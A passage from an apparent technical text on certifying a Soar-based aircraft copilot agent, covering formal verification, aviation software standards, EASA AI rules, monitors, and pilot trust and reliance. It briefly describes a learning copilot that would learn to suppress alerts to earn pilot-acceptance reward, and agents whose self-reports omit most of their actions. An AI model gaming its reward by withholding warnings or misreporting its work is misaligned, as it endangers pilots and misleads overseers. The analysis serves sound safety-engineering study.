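The first doubt is that the translator is wrong. How much this weakens a proof depends on how likely a bad translation is to hide a fault. Suppose the checker always reports a proof for a correct agent, and reports one for a faulty agent in 10% of cases because the translation has lost the run that contains the fault. A proof is then ten times as likely if the agent is correct as if it is faulty. An engineer who gave even odds before the check should now put the probability of a correct agent at 10/11, or 91%. If a second team writes its own translator and also gets a proof, the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 100 and the probability to 99%. But if both teams misread the same page of Soar's documentation, the second proof adds nothing. A model with no runs yields a proof whether or not the agent is correct, so the ratio is 1 and the proof has no value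 as evidence.

Checking properties that should fail and replaying counterexamples on the real agent reduce this doubt but do not remove it. Writing the agent in Gwendolen would remove most of it, because AJPF checks the agent's own program code, as Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) note in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. The remaining doubt would be about the compiler and the onboard virtual machine, which many other programs also rely on.

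The second doubt is that the environment model is too narrow, for example because it excludes a GPS signal that recovers halfway through the diagnosis. The best answer is to let the signal take any value at any step and repeat the check. If the property still holds, the doubt is resolved. If it fails, the counterexample shows which restriction the proof depends on, and a monitor can count how often real flights break it. Suppose this happens on 1 flight in 1,000. The manufacturer can no longer claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from the proof alone, and has to show separately that the agent copes with at least nine in ten of those flights, and more once other failures are counted.

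The third doubt is that errors in perception are correlated. The agent checks GPS against Lidar and the inertial unit. If Lidar and the inertial unit are each wrong on 1 flight in 1,000, independently, both are wrong on 1 in a million. But if the inertial unit is wrong on a tenth of the flights on which Lidar is wrong, both are wrong on 1 in 10,000, which uses up the whole allowance. This could happen because an inertial unit drifts and needs regular corrections from another sensor. If the corrections come from Lidar, Lidar's errors carry over to the inertial unit. More test flights would be a slow way to settle this. It is better to stop the corrections while any sensor is in doubt, or to add a position from a ground station.

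*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. Its example is the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. When there is a doubt about a claim like this, the people making the case can show that the doubt is unfounded, change the system so that it no longer matters, or accept it as a residual risk. If a significant doubt can't be handled in any of these ways, the case fails. The method doesn't define how much residual risk is acceptable, so the people applying it have to set that limit for each system. For the copilot, the limit should be set before the work on doubts begins, because a team that is behind schedule will tend to judge most remaining doubts to be small.

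### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that it is unsafe instead. The standard example of this bias is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe because of its long service record, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

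Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for doubts, or defeaters, part of the method. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how safety-case authors write counterclaims, which state the opposite of a claim, and whole counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also allows for the doubt that personal bias has affected the case. To make the search more systematic, Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted real defeaters into seven broad categories that a reviewer can work through.

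This answers Leveson's objection only if the people writing the counter-case want it to succeed. A team that has to record doubts about its own product can easily pick ones it already knows how to answer, and a long list of defeated doubts then looks reassuring only because of how they were chosen. The counter-case should come from people whose bonus doesn't depend on the release date.

One can also measure how well the reviewers find flaws. Suppose the safety manager plants ten flaws in the copilot's case, such as an incomplete list of failures or a test on the wrong software version. The reviewers find eight of them, along with 12 real flaws. If real flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 80% of the real flaws, so the case had about 15 and about three remain. Subtle flaws that nobody thought to plant may be harder to find, so the true number could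 be higher.

### What a proof counts for under DO-178C

A manufacturer convinced by its own safety case may still need someone else's approval. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, and stresses that this assessment is legal rather than scientific. Regulators rely on standards, which describe what counts as showing compliance.

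For aircraft software, the main document is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA and recognised by European authorities as ED-12C. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) and none (E). An applicant must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. These objectives cover the plans, requirements, design, code and tests, and the links between them. For example, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement.

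A supplement, DO-333, lets the applicant meet some of these objectives with formal proofs in place of reviews and tests. It sets three main conditions. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning. The method must be sound, so that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. And the applicant must state and justify every assumption. The model that nuXmv checks meets the first condition, but Soar's rule language doesn't. Credit for a proof therefore depends on translating the rules into the model, which is the least supported step.

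If proofs replace tests, the applicant also needs a substitute for measuring which parts of the code the tests have run. DO-333 calls for evidence that the requirements are complete and that the program has no unintended dependencies or leftover code. The urban copilot's property about choosing a sensor would not pass as complete, because it leaves later switches unrestricted.

Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still necessary, because a proof about a model doesn't cover memory limits or the wiring of the display. The program that runs the rules needs evidence too, because a proof about fifteen Soar rules doesn't verify Soar itself. Soar's matching and selection code would also run on the aircraft and would have to meet the objectives for the same level. For a small agent, producing this evidence could easily be more work than everything to do with the rules.

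### Qualifying the translator and the checker

A tool has to be qualified if its output replaces work that people would otherwise do and nobody checks it. A companion document, DO-330, defines five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The level depends on how much damage the tool could do.

| What the tool could do wrong | Example | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
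|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the on-board program | A generator that writes flight code from a verified model | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies leaving out other work | A model checker whose proof is the reason for omitting a check during flight | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | A model checker that replaces a review of the same property | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

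A translator from Soar to nuXmv belongs in one of the lower two rows. Its mistakes can hide a fault in the agent but can't introduce one, because the translated model doesn't run on the aircraft. At TQL-5, the applicant mainly has to specify what the tool should do in this project and show that it does so, without documenting how it was developed. A university tool could meet these requirements. The published translators would still have trouble, because a specification would have to exclude agents whose operators can tie, and the tool would have to recognise those agents.

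There is also a way to avoid qualifying the model checker. When it proves a property φ by induction, it can print the formula I that it used, and a second, simpler program can confirm three statements:

- Init → I: the formula holds at the start.
- I ∧ T → I′: no step of the model can make it false.
- I → φ: it implies the property.

If the three statements are true, it doesn't matter that the checker may have needed hours and a million lines of code to find I. The applicant then has to trust the second program instead of the checker, but still has to trust the translator, because all three statements are about the translated model.

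The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the same principle to tools that contain AI. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, and that otherwise it needs a qualification level that matches the risk. A language model that drafts rules for the copilot could therefore be exempt, provided that the verification of those rules is complete enough to meet this condition.

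### Decisions with and without written rules

DO-178C assumes that somebody can write down what the software should do, but nobody has done so for some of a copilot's decisions. Fisher and colleagues therefore divide an autonomous system into three layers and consider certification for each separately.

The reactions layer handles fast, low-level responses, such as holding an altitude in gusty wind. Engineers already certify these with control theory and testing. The rules layer handles decisions covered by written rules, such as those in flight manuals or traffic law. A regulator can ask for proof that the agent follows these rules, much as an examiner tests a student pilot. The principles layer handles situations that no rule covers, or where following a rule would do more harm than breaking it. The agent then has to weigh general principles, such as protecting people before property, and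 somebody has to rank them beforehand.

The advice about sensors falls almost entirely in the rules layer, which makes it a good first candidate for certification. The exception is when all three sensors disagree. No manual specifies which one to trust in that case, so the designer should have the copilot report the disagreement to the pilot and recommend nothing. Choosing where to land with an empty battery and no clear pad, however, unavoidably falls in the principles layer.

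Fisher and colleagues want certification to consider a system's reasons too. A car that speeds because it has a wrong belief about the limit needs a different correction from one that speeds deliberately to avoid an accident. Even the deliberate case is contested, because German law at the time of writing did not allow speeding to save a life. Luckcuck and colleagues describe how an inspector could ask a robot in a nuclear waste store why it can't go to a certain point. The robot tries the instruction without moving, finds that it fails, and replies that the point is too close to a storage drum. The inspector can test a safety rule in this way before the robot enters the building.

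The rules layer is difficult because the rules are written in ordinary language. Fisher and colleagues consider it currently impossible to translate written standards directly into formal specifications that a tool can check, and they add that most standards contain little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty. Someone therefore has to write the formulas by hand, and the regulator has to agree that each formula means the same as its rule. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating the formulas back into ordinary language, so that people without training in formal methods can compare the result with the original rules.

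### The rules in late 2026

EASA is still writing its rules on AI. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general specifications on trustworthy AI. A second proposal is meant to fit these into the existing regulations for aircraft, air traffic and other domains. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet issued its responses or the second proposal. Until the rules are final, manufacturers can only prepare for them.

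The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap. Its duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), but for civil aviation the Act works mainly through the sector's own legislation, so the matter returns to EASA.

A copilot written in Soar does not obviously count as AI under these rules. EASA recognises a category called logic- and knowledge-based AI, which Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, defines as solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base, with expert systems as one example. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, explains that this category excludes traditional programs whose rules are all written into the code and fully traceable. A Soar agent's rules are written by hand, but a general engine combines them at run time, possibly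 in ways the programmer never considered, so the agent either counts as AI or comes very close.

According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist or cooperate with people, and leaves knowledge-based systems for later. A neural network that reads runway images therefore has draft specifications, while a copilot with readable rules has only the concept paper, which is guidance without legal force. The paper's proposed third issue appeared on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. It adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and advanced automation (EASA, 2026).

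SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American regulator, gave June 2026 as the target, with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot still to deal with. The date has since slipped, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first issue, as presented, covers only supervised learning that is finished before deployment. It applies only up to Level C, which excludes systems whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The presenters' reasoning is that a trained model, once deployed, is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

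UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020 and now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case with independent assessment. It lists many topics that the case must address but sets no pass mark for performance. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For the copilot, one indicator could be the share of warnings that pilots answer late. If that share rose above 1 in 40, claim C4 would be false and the manufacturer would have to revise the case or stop flying.

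| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | In use since 2011 | No special provision; changed software needs new verification before release |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed | No route proposed for it |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 3 | Proposal, comments closed | Not among the announced additions; Issue 2 assumed a model frozen before approval |
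| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Excluded from the first issue |
| UL 4600 | Third edition in use | Permitted if the safety case shows that changes keep the vehicle safe |

None of the aviation documents offers a route to acceptance for an agent that adds rules in flight. EASA and the SAE group plan to cover reinforcement learning, but a manufacturer can use that training method on the ground and freeze the result. EUROCAE expects to publish a first analysis of what it would require in June 2027.

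A learned threshold may be easier to get accepted than a learned rule. Aircraft software already contains values that adapt in flight, such as the error estimates in a navigation filter. Nobody treats a change in these values as a software change, because engineers have verified the program for every value the estimates can take. If the copilot's proof covers every threshold that the learner can set during a flight, the applicant can argue that the threshold is the same kind of value. This argument is untested, and an authority may still object that the pilot can't predict when the warning will come.

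### Advising, acting under supervision and acting alone

EASA classifies AI systems by who makes the decisions. At Level 1, the system assists and the human makes every decision. At Level 2, the system can act by itself while a human oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it acts with little or no human involvement in real time. Level 0 covers systems that have no direct contact with a user, so it does not apply to a copilot.

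The more authority the agent has, the fewer of its mistakes a person will catch. Suppose the pilot catches nine in ten wrong switches when each needs approval, but only half when the agent switches by itself and the pilot has a few seconds to reverse it. The table shows how reliable the agent must be if wrong switches may affect at most 1 flight in 10,000.

| | Advises | Acts under supervision | Acts alone |
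|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that the pilot stops | 90% | 50% | None |
| Highest acceptable error rate of the agent | 1 in 1,000 flights | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failure-free flights needed for 95% confidence | About 3,000 | About 15,000 | About 30,000 |
| Main addition to the safety case | Evidence that pilots reject bad advice | Evidence that they notice and reverse a bad action in time | A verified fallback for every phase of the flight |

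The low requirement for the agent in the first column depends entirely on the 90% figure. If pilots approve nearly everything, the advising agent needs the same error rate as one that acts alone. EASA warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

An agent that acts under supervision also needs actions that a pilot can reverse. A pilot can easily undo a switch from GPS to Lidar, but not a diversion that has already used a few minutes of battery. The agent should therefore ask for approval before diverting, even if it may change sensors by itself. When the agent's authority differs between actions, the safety case needs a separate argument for each.

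An agent that acts alone has nobody to hand over to. Rushby observes that present automation hands control back to the pilot when things get difficult, often without warning. On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after the airspeed sensors iced up. Pilots learn to hold pitch and thrust in that situation, and Rushby argues that automation could do this as well or better. But he notes that a mode for situations with no truly safe option lies outside standard certification concepts. Such a mode must not become an excuse for poor design or switch on by accident. For the copilot, it would move the hardest decisions into the principles layer, which has no written rules to verify against.

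According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's concept paper proposes two options for Level 3. Either a remote human intervenes when the system raises an alert, or a separate system replaces human oversight. The second option is a runtime monitor with legal responsibilities, and it would need its own safety case. If a sensor error could cause a crash and no pilot is there to prevent it, the failure is catastrophic and the software belongs at software Level A, where the SAE and EUROCAE standard does not cover any part that uses machine learning.

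Under the concept paper, EASA may also lower the required level by one step if the applicant can demonstrate a net safety benefit, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Pilots are likely to watch this closely. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents them, considers systems whose decision-making nobody can follow unsuitable for such applications and denies that the label "AI" justifies a lower level of control or understanding. An agent with readable rules is easier to defend against these objections, as long as the neural networks that supply its beliefs don't make the decisions in practice.

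A manufacturer will probably start with an agent that only gives advice and ask for more authority later. The concept paper allows for "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real flights without influencing them and engineers compare its decisions with the pilot's. This provides good evidence about how often the agent is wrong, but none about how often a pilot would stop a wrong action, because no pilot has seen one. The 50% in the second column would therefore still have to come from a simulator.

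## Matching people's reliance to what the agent can do

The safety case for an advisory copilot depends on how often the pilot accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. A model checker cannot prove these rates, and they can change in service even if the agent's rules stay the same, because pilots form their own opinions of the agent.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is how well the agent does what people rely on it to do. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on it, and reliance is actually doing so. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes trust as an attitude in which a person expects the machine to help them reach a goal, although the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which leads to an intention and then to behaviour, unless something such as lack of time intervenes. Trustworthiness,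 trust and reliance can therefore each occur without the other two.

| What is present | Example |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness only | The copilot detects nearly every sensor fault, but the pilot remembers a bad earlier version, ignores its warnings and compares the sensors by hand |
| Trust only | The pilot believes in a copilot that has a faulty rule for choosing landing sites, but is too busy to ask for its advice |
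| Reliance only | The copilot is unreliable and the pilot knows it, but the airline's procedure requires pilots to follow its advice |

A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether pilots use the copilot well. Engineers also have to record which recommendations pilots accept and whether those recommendations were right.

Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the machine can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also want trust to have resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and to be specific to each function. Suppose the copilot is right about 99% of sensor faults but only 80% of landing sites. A pilot who expects it to be right 90% of the time on both trusts its sensor warnings too little and its landing advice too much.

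Trust also has to change when the agent does. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, criticise models that treat trust as fixed, and examine how it rises and falls over time. *CRiDiT* (2026) presents a test system that estimates a person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness at every step, and reports that people's trust hardly responded when the machine got worse. In one session, the machine's estimated trustworthiness fell from 0.925 to 0.730 while the participant's trust stayed at 0.658. At the next step, trust rose to 0.876 although the machine had not improved. These figures come from one non-expert working on a legal task, but a pilot whose copilot has just learned a bad preference could react the same way.

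### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

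Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made up the suggestions, so these figures do not describe any real product, but a copilot would also build up a record of good advice before its first serious mistake.

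A 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller effect among people who had made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). At the overall rates, the feedback would lower average accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about 74% of cases. In a cockpit, however, accepting one wrong recommendation can do far more harm than rejecting several right ones.

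Under-reliance can be just as serious. In 1988, the combat system on the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount this case in *What is Human in Judgment?* and compare over-reliance and under-reliance in one experiment. They asked 236 cadets at the West Point military academy to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task earlier. After giving an answer, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected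 correct advice in about 45% of these trials.

The 45% is probably too high, because it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice. The cadets got 77% of their practice trials right. If half of the advice was correct, as the design implies, correct advice would have contradicted them in only about 60 of their 516 trials, yet the published count of rejections is 229. The public got 52% right in practice. By the same estimate, correct advice contradicted them in about 380 trials, and they kept their wrong answer in roughly 300 of these. This still looks like strong under-reliance, but advice that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss. The participants did not know this, though they could check the advice against a printed guide.

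Trained pilots may do better than the average participant in such experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-reliance and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the four that did not find over-reliance all tested experts on tasks from their own work. But the radiologists were experts too, and most of them still followed the wrong suggestions.

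Verification may even make over-reliance more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more over-reliance errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Pilots get less practice at catching the copilot's mistakes when it makes fewer of them.

### Ten false alerts for every real one

Good detection figures do not guarantee that pilots will take alerts seriously. Suppose a sensor fault is present in 1 of 1,000 checks. The copilot detects 99% of faults and raises a false alert in 1% of checks where the sensors are sound. This is what happens in 100,000 checks:

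| | Fault present | Sensors sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, or about 9%. Detecting every fault would raise this to 9.1%, because the false alerts come from the far larger number of sound checks. The false-alert rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alerts to be real, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten to be real.

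If the copilot makes 100 checks per flight, the pilot sees about one alert per flight and a real one every ten flights. False alarms often make people stop using automation, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). A pilot who stops answering alerts after five false ones in a row has a 62% chance of stopping after the first five alerts. The proof assumed that the pilot would answer, so it no longer applies after that point.

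A pilot who presses "disagree" out of habit is harder to detect, because a monitor that only checks whether the pilot answers will miss the habit. Engineers therefore need to measure how many real faults pilots accept, for example by injecting faults in a simulator.

False alerts also affect a copilot agent that learns its pilot's preferences. An agent that earns +1 for each alert the pilot accepts and −1 for each one the pilot rejects will average −0.82 per alert if the pilot correctly accepts real alerts and rejects false ones. It will tend to learn not to give alerts wherever its designers let it learn whether to give them.

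A less sensitive detector can make the team safer if it raises fewer false alerts. Suppose pilots act on half of the alerts when 9% are real, but on 95% of them when 90% are real. With the copilot above, the team would deal with about 50 of the 100 faults. With a copilot that detected only 90% of faults but had a false-alert rate of 0.01%, the team would deal with about 86.

The copilot could also warn only after two alerts in a row. If the fault persists and the checks are independent, it still detects 98% of faults, and 91% of its warnings are real. But if a false alert has a 50% chance of recurring at the next check, only 16% of its warnings are real.

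*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* describes a copilot agent that switches to a reliable sensor by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds and the error has reached the safety range. This protects against an unresponsive pilot, but with error rates like those in the table, ten of every eleven such switches would be unnecessary. An unnecessary switch is harmless only if the replacement sensor works.

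A verifier can also make the model of the pilot more realistic. Wang and Pinto include trust, complacency and vigilance among the possible hidden states in a model of a human operator. Even a simple counter of false alerts would help. After five in a row, the modelled pilot may ignore any alert, and the model checker can then determine whether the aircraft stays safe when the pilot does so.

### Showing the limits of the proof

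Pilots can match their trust to a proof only if they know what it covers. The proof's assumptions contain this information, but they are written in temporal logic, which is impractical to read during an approach. The display could instead show that engineers have verified the advice for one failed sensor at a time, and warn pilots when a runtime monitor detects that two have failed.

The aircraft-identification experiment suggests that such statements work better with trained people. Kahn and colleagues told some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and others that testing was still in progress. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as tested and 4.6% when it was not. For members of the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. However, the labels were unrelated to the adviser's real accuracy, because the experimenters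 chose at random whether its advice was correct. The word "verified" on a cockpit display could likewise increase reliance in situations that the proof does not cover.

Information about the individual case may help people decide when to rely on an agent. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which of the two additions helped. For a copilot, an independent sensor or monitor could control the traffic light.

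Experience can calibrate trust too. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned over 50 trials to correct for an AI that overstated or understated its confidence, although some did not. A pilot who gets one real alert every ten flights would need about 500 flights to see 50, so this training belongs in a simulator. Instructors would have to tell pilots how much rarer real faults are in service than in the simulator, or pilots would expect most alerts in the air to be real.

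### Explanations from the agent's own rules

A rule-based agent can explain a decision using the beliefs and rules that produced it. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a robot that heads for waypoint C instead of B. When the operator asks why, an explanation program finds the belief that triggered the change and reports that there is an obstacle on the way to B. It could add a camera image for the operator to check. By contrast, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that autonomous agents' reports on their own work mentioned only about 9% of the actions they had carried out.

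An agent can explain its reasoning accurately and still give wrong advice. Suppose the copilot recommends Lidar because Lidar and the inertial unit agree with each other and GPS disagrees with both. If the inertial unit takes its corrections from a faulty Lidar, the explanation is accurate but the advice is wrong. The pilot may well accept the advice because the reason sounds sensible.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation should therefore give the pilot something to check. "Lidar places the aircraft over the river" does this, because the pilot can look out of the window, but "GPS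 disagrees with the other two sensors" does not. The 2025 copilot's map helps because it marks all three positions and describes the gap between them as within a building, within a block or across town.

Rejecting advice should also take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

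An explanation can improve some decisions and worsen others. Suppose one raises pilots' acceptance of right recommendations from 80% to 95%, and of wrong ones from 30% to 50%. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, pilots accept 147 more right ones and four more wrong ones per 1,000 recommendations. The explanation helps overall only if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than about 37 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. An average satisfaction score would not measure this trade-off.

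### Announcing what the agent has learned

When a copilot learns a new preference, the pilot's understanding of it becomes outdated. The 2025 copilot's display is meant to keep the pilot informed, but its developers describe the colours both as red and green and as white (level 1 alert) and red (level 2 alert). Because they tested it with a scripted pilot, the results do not show whether real pilots would understand the display or notice a change.

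In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested ways of showing people such changes. Their 280 participants corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each round of corrections, the agent received an update that could make it better or worse. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose one. Some saw them on the grid they had just corrected, some on a random grid, and some on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group only received a notice of the update.

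When an update made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the greatest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while those who saw the familiar grid did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An update can fix the mistake a person has just corrected but cause others elsewhere, and a replay of the familiar situation shows only the improvement. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking pilots which display they prefer would be a poor way to choose one.

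For a rule-based copilot, a model checker could find the most revealing example. The verifier runs the old and new rules on the same inputs and checks that they always choose the same action. Each counterexample is a situation in which they differ. If the copilot has learned to stay silent about medium-sized GPS errors, the display could show the aircraft drifting towards a building while the old version warns the pilot and the new one doesn't. The pilot could then accept or reject the change before the next flight.

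### Does it help if the agent reasons like a person?

One argument for cognitive agents is that people find them easier to trust because they reason as people do. Similarity does seem to increase acceptance, as Lee and See report that people more readily accept software whose apparent personality resembles their own. Dominant users tend to prefer advice worded as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tend to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". But neither wording makes the advice more accurate, so trust gained this way is not calibrated to what the agent can do.

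It is more plausible that explicit beliefs and goals help a pilot predict what the agent will do, but the evidence is thin. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that referred to the agent's goal. The larger study's researchers acknowledged that those explanations were also longer and more detailed. Nor does preferring an explanation show that people make better decisions with it.

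The resemblance can also mislead, because a pilot who thinks of the agent as a colleague may not expect gaps that a human wouldn't have. A human copilot who handles engine failures well will probably also notice smoke in the cabin, but a Soar agent without a rule about smoke will not. No human would mishandle the throttle only at exactly 0.9, as the urban copilot did.

A fair test would compare two copilots that make the same recommendations, including the same mistakes. One would explain its beliefs and goals, and the other would only display the sensor values. If the claim is true in the sense that matters for safety, pilots with the copilot that explains itself should accept more of the right recommendations without accepting more of the wrong ones.

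### Who answers for an approved decision

Suppose the pilot approves a switch to Lidar, Lidar is wrong, and the aircraft hits a building. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, so any inquiry will start with the pilot. But it would be unfair to hold only the pilot responsible if they could not have known the advice was wrong, or were not free to refuse it. The agent cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so the rest of the responsibility falls on the people who built it and put it into service. A reasonable division of responsibility depends on what led to the switch.

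| What led to the switch | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The display warned that the advice was outside the verified conditions, and the pilot approved it anyway | The pilot |
| Lidar and the inertial unit shared a fault that the safety case had ruled out, and the display looked normal | The manufacturer |
| The airline told its pilots to accept all sensor advice | The airline |
| The pilot did not answer, and the agent switched after five seconds | Whoever decided that silence counts as consent |

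Kahn and colleagues make the same point about armed forces, attributing errors to the senior people who decided on the procedures if those procedures led personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted. Courts may divide liability differently. Learning also complicates the matter, because one pilot's rejections could teach the copilot to withhold a warning that the next pilot needs.

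The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that over-reliance appears to vary with accountability, so holding pilots accountable may make them check more carefully. However, accountability does not help them find a fault that no instrument shows.

A readable agent makes an inquiry easier, because a log can record its beliefs, the rule that fired, what the display showed and how long the pilot took to answer. The log cannot show whether the pilot understood the advice, but if records from many flights show that pilots approve nearly every recommendation within a second, right or wrong, their approval is not working as a check. A manufacturer that knows this and still counts on pilots to catch nine in ten mistakes would share responsibility for the next mistake they miss.
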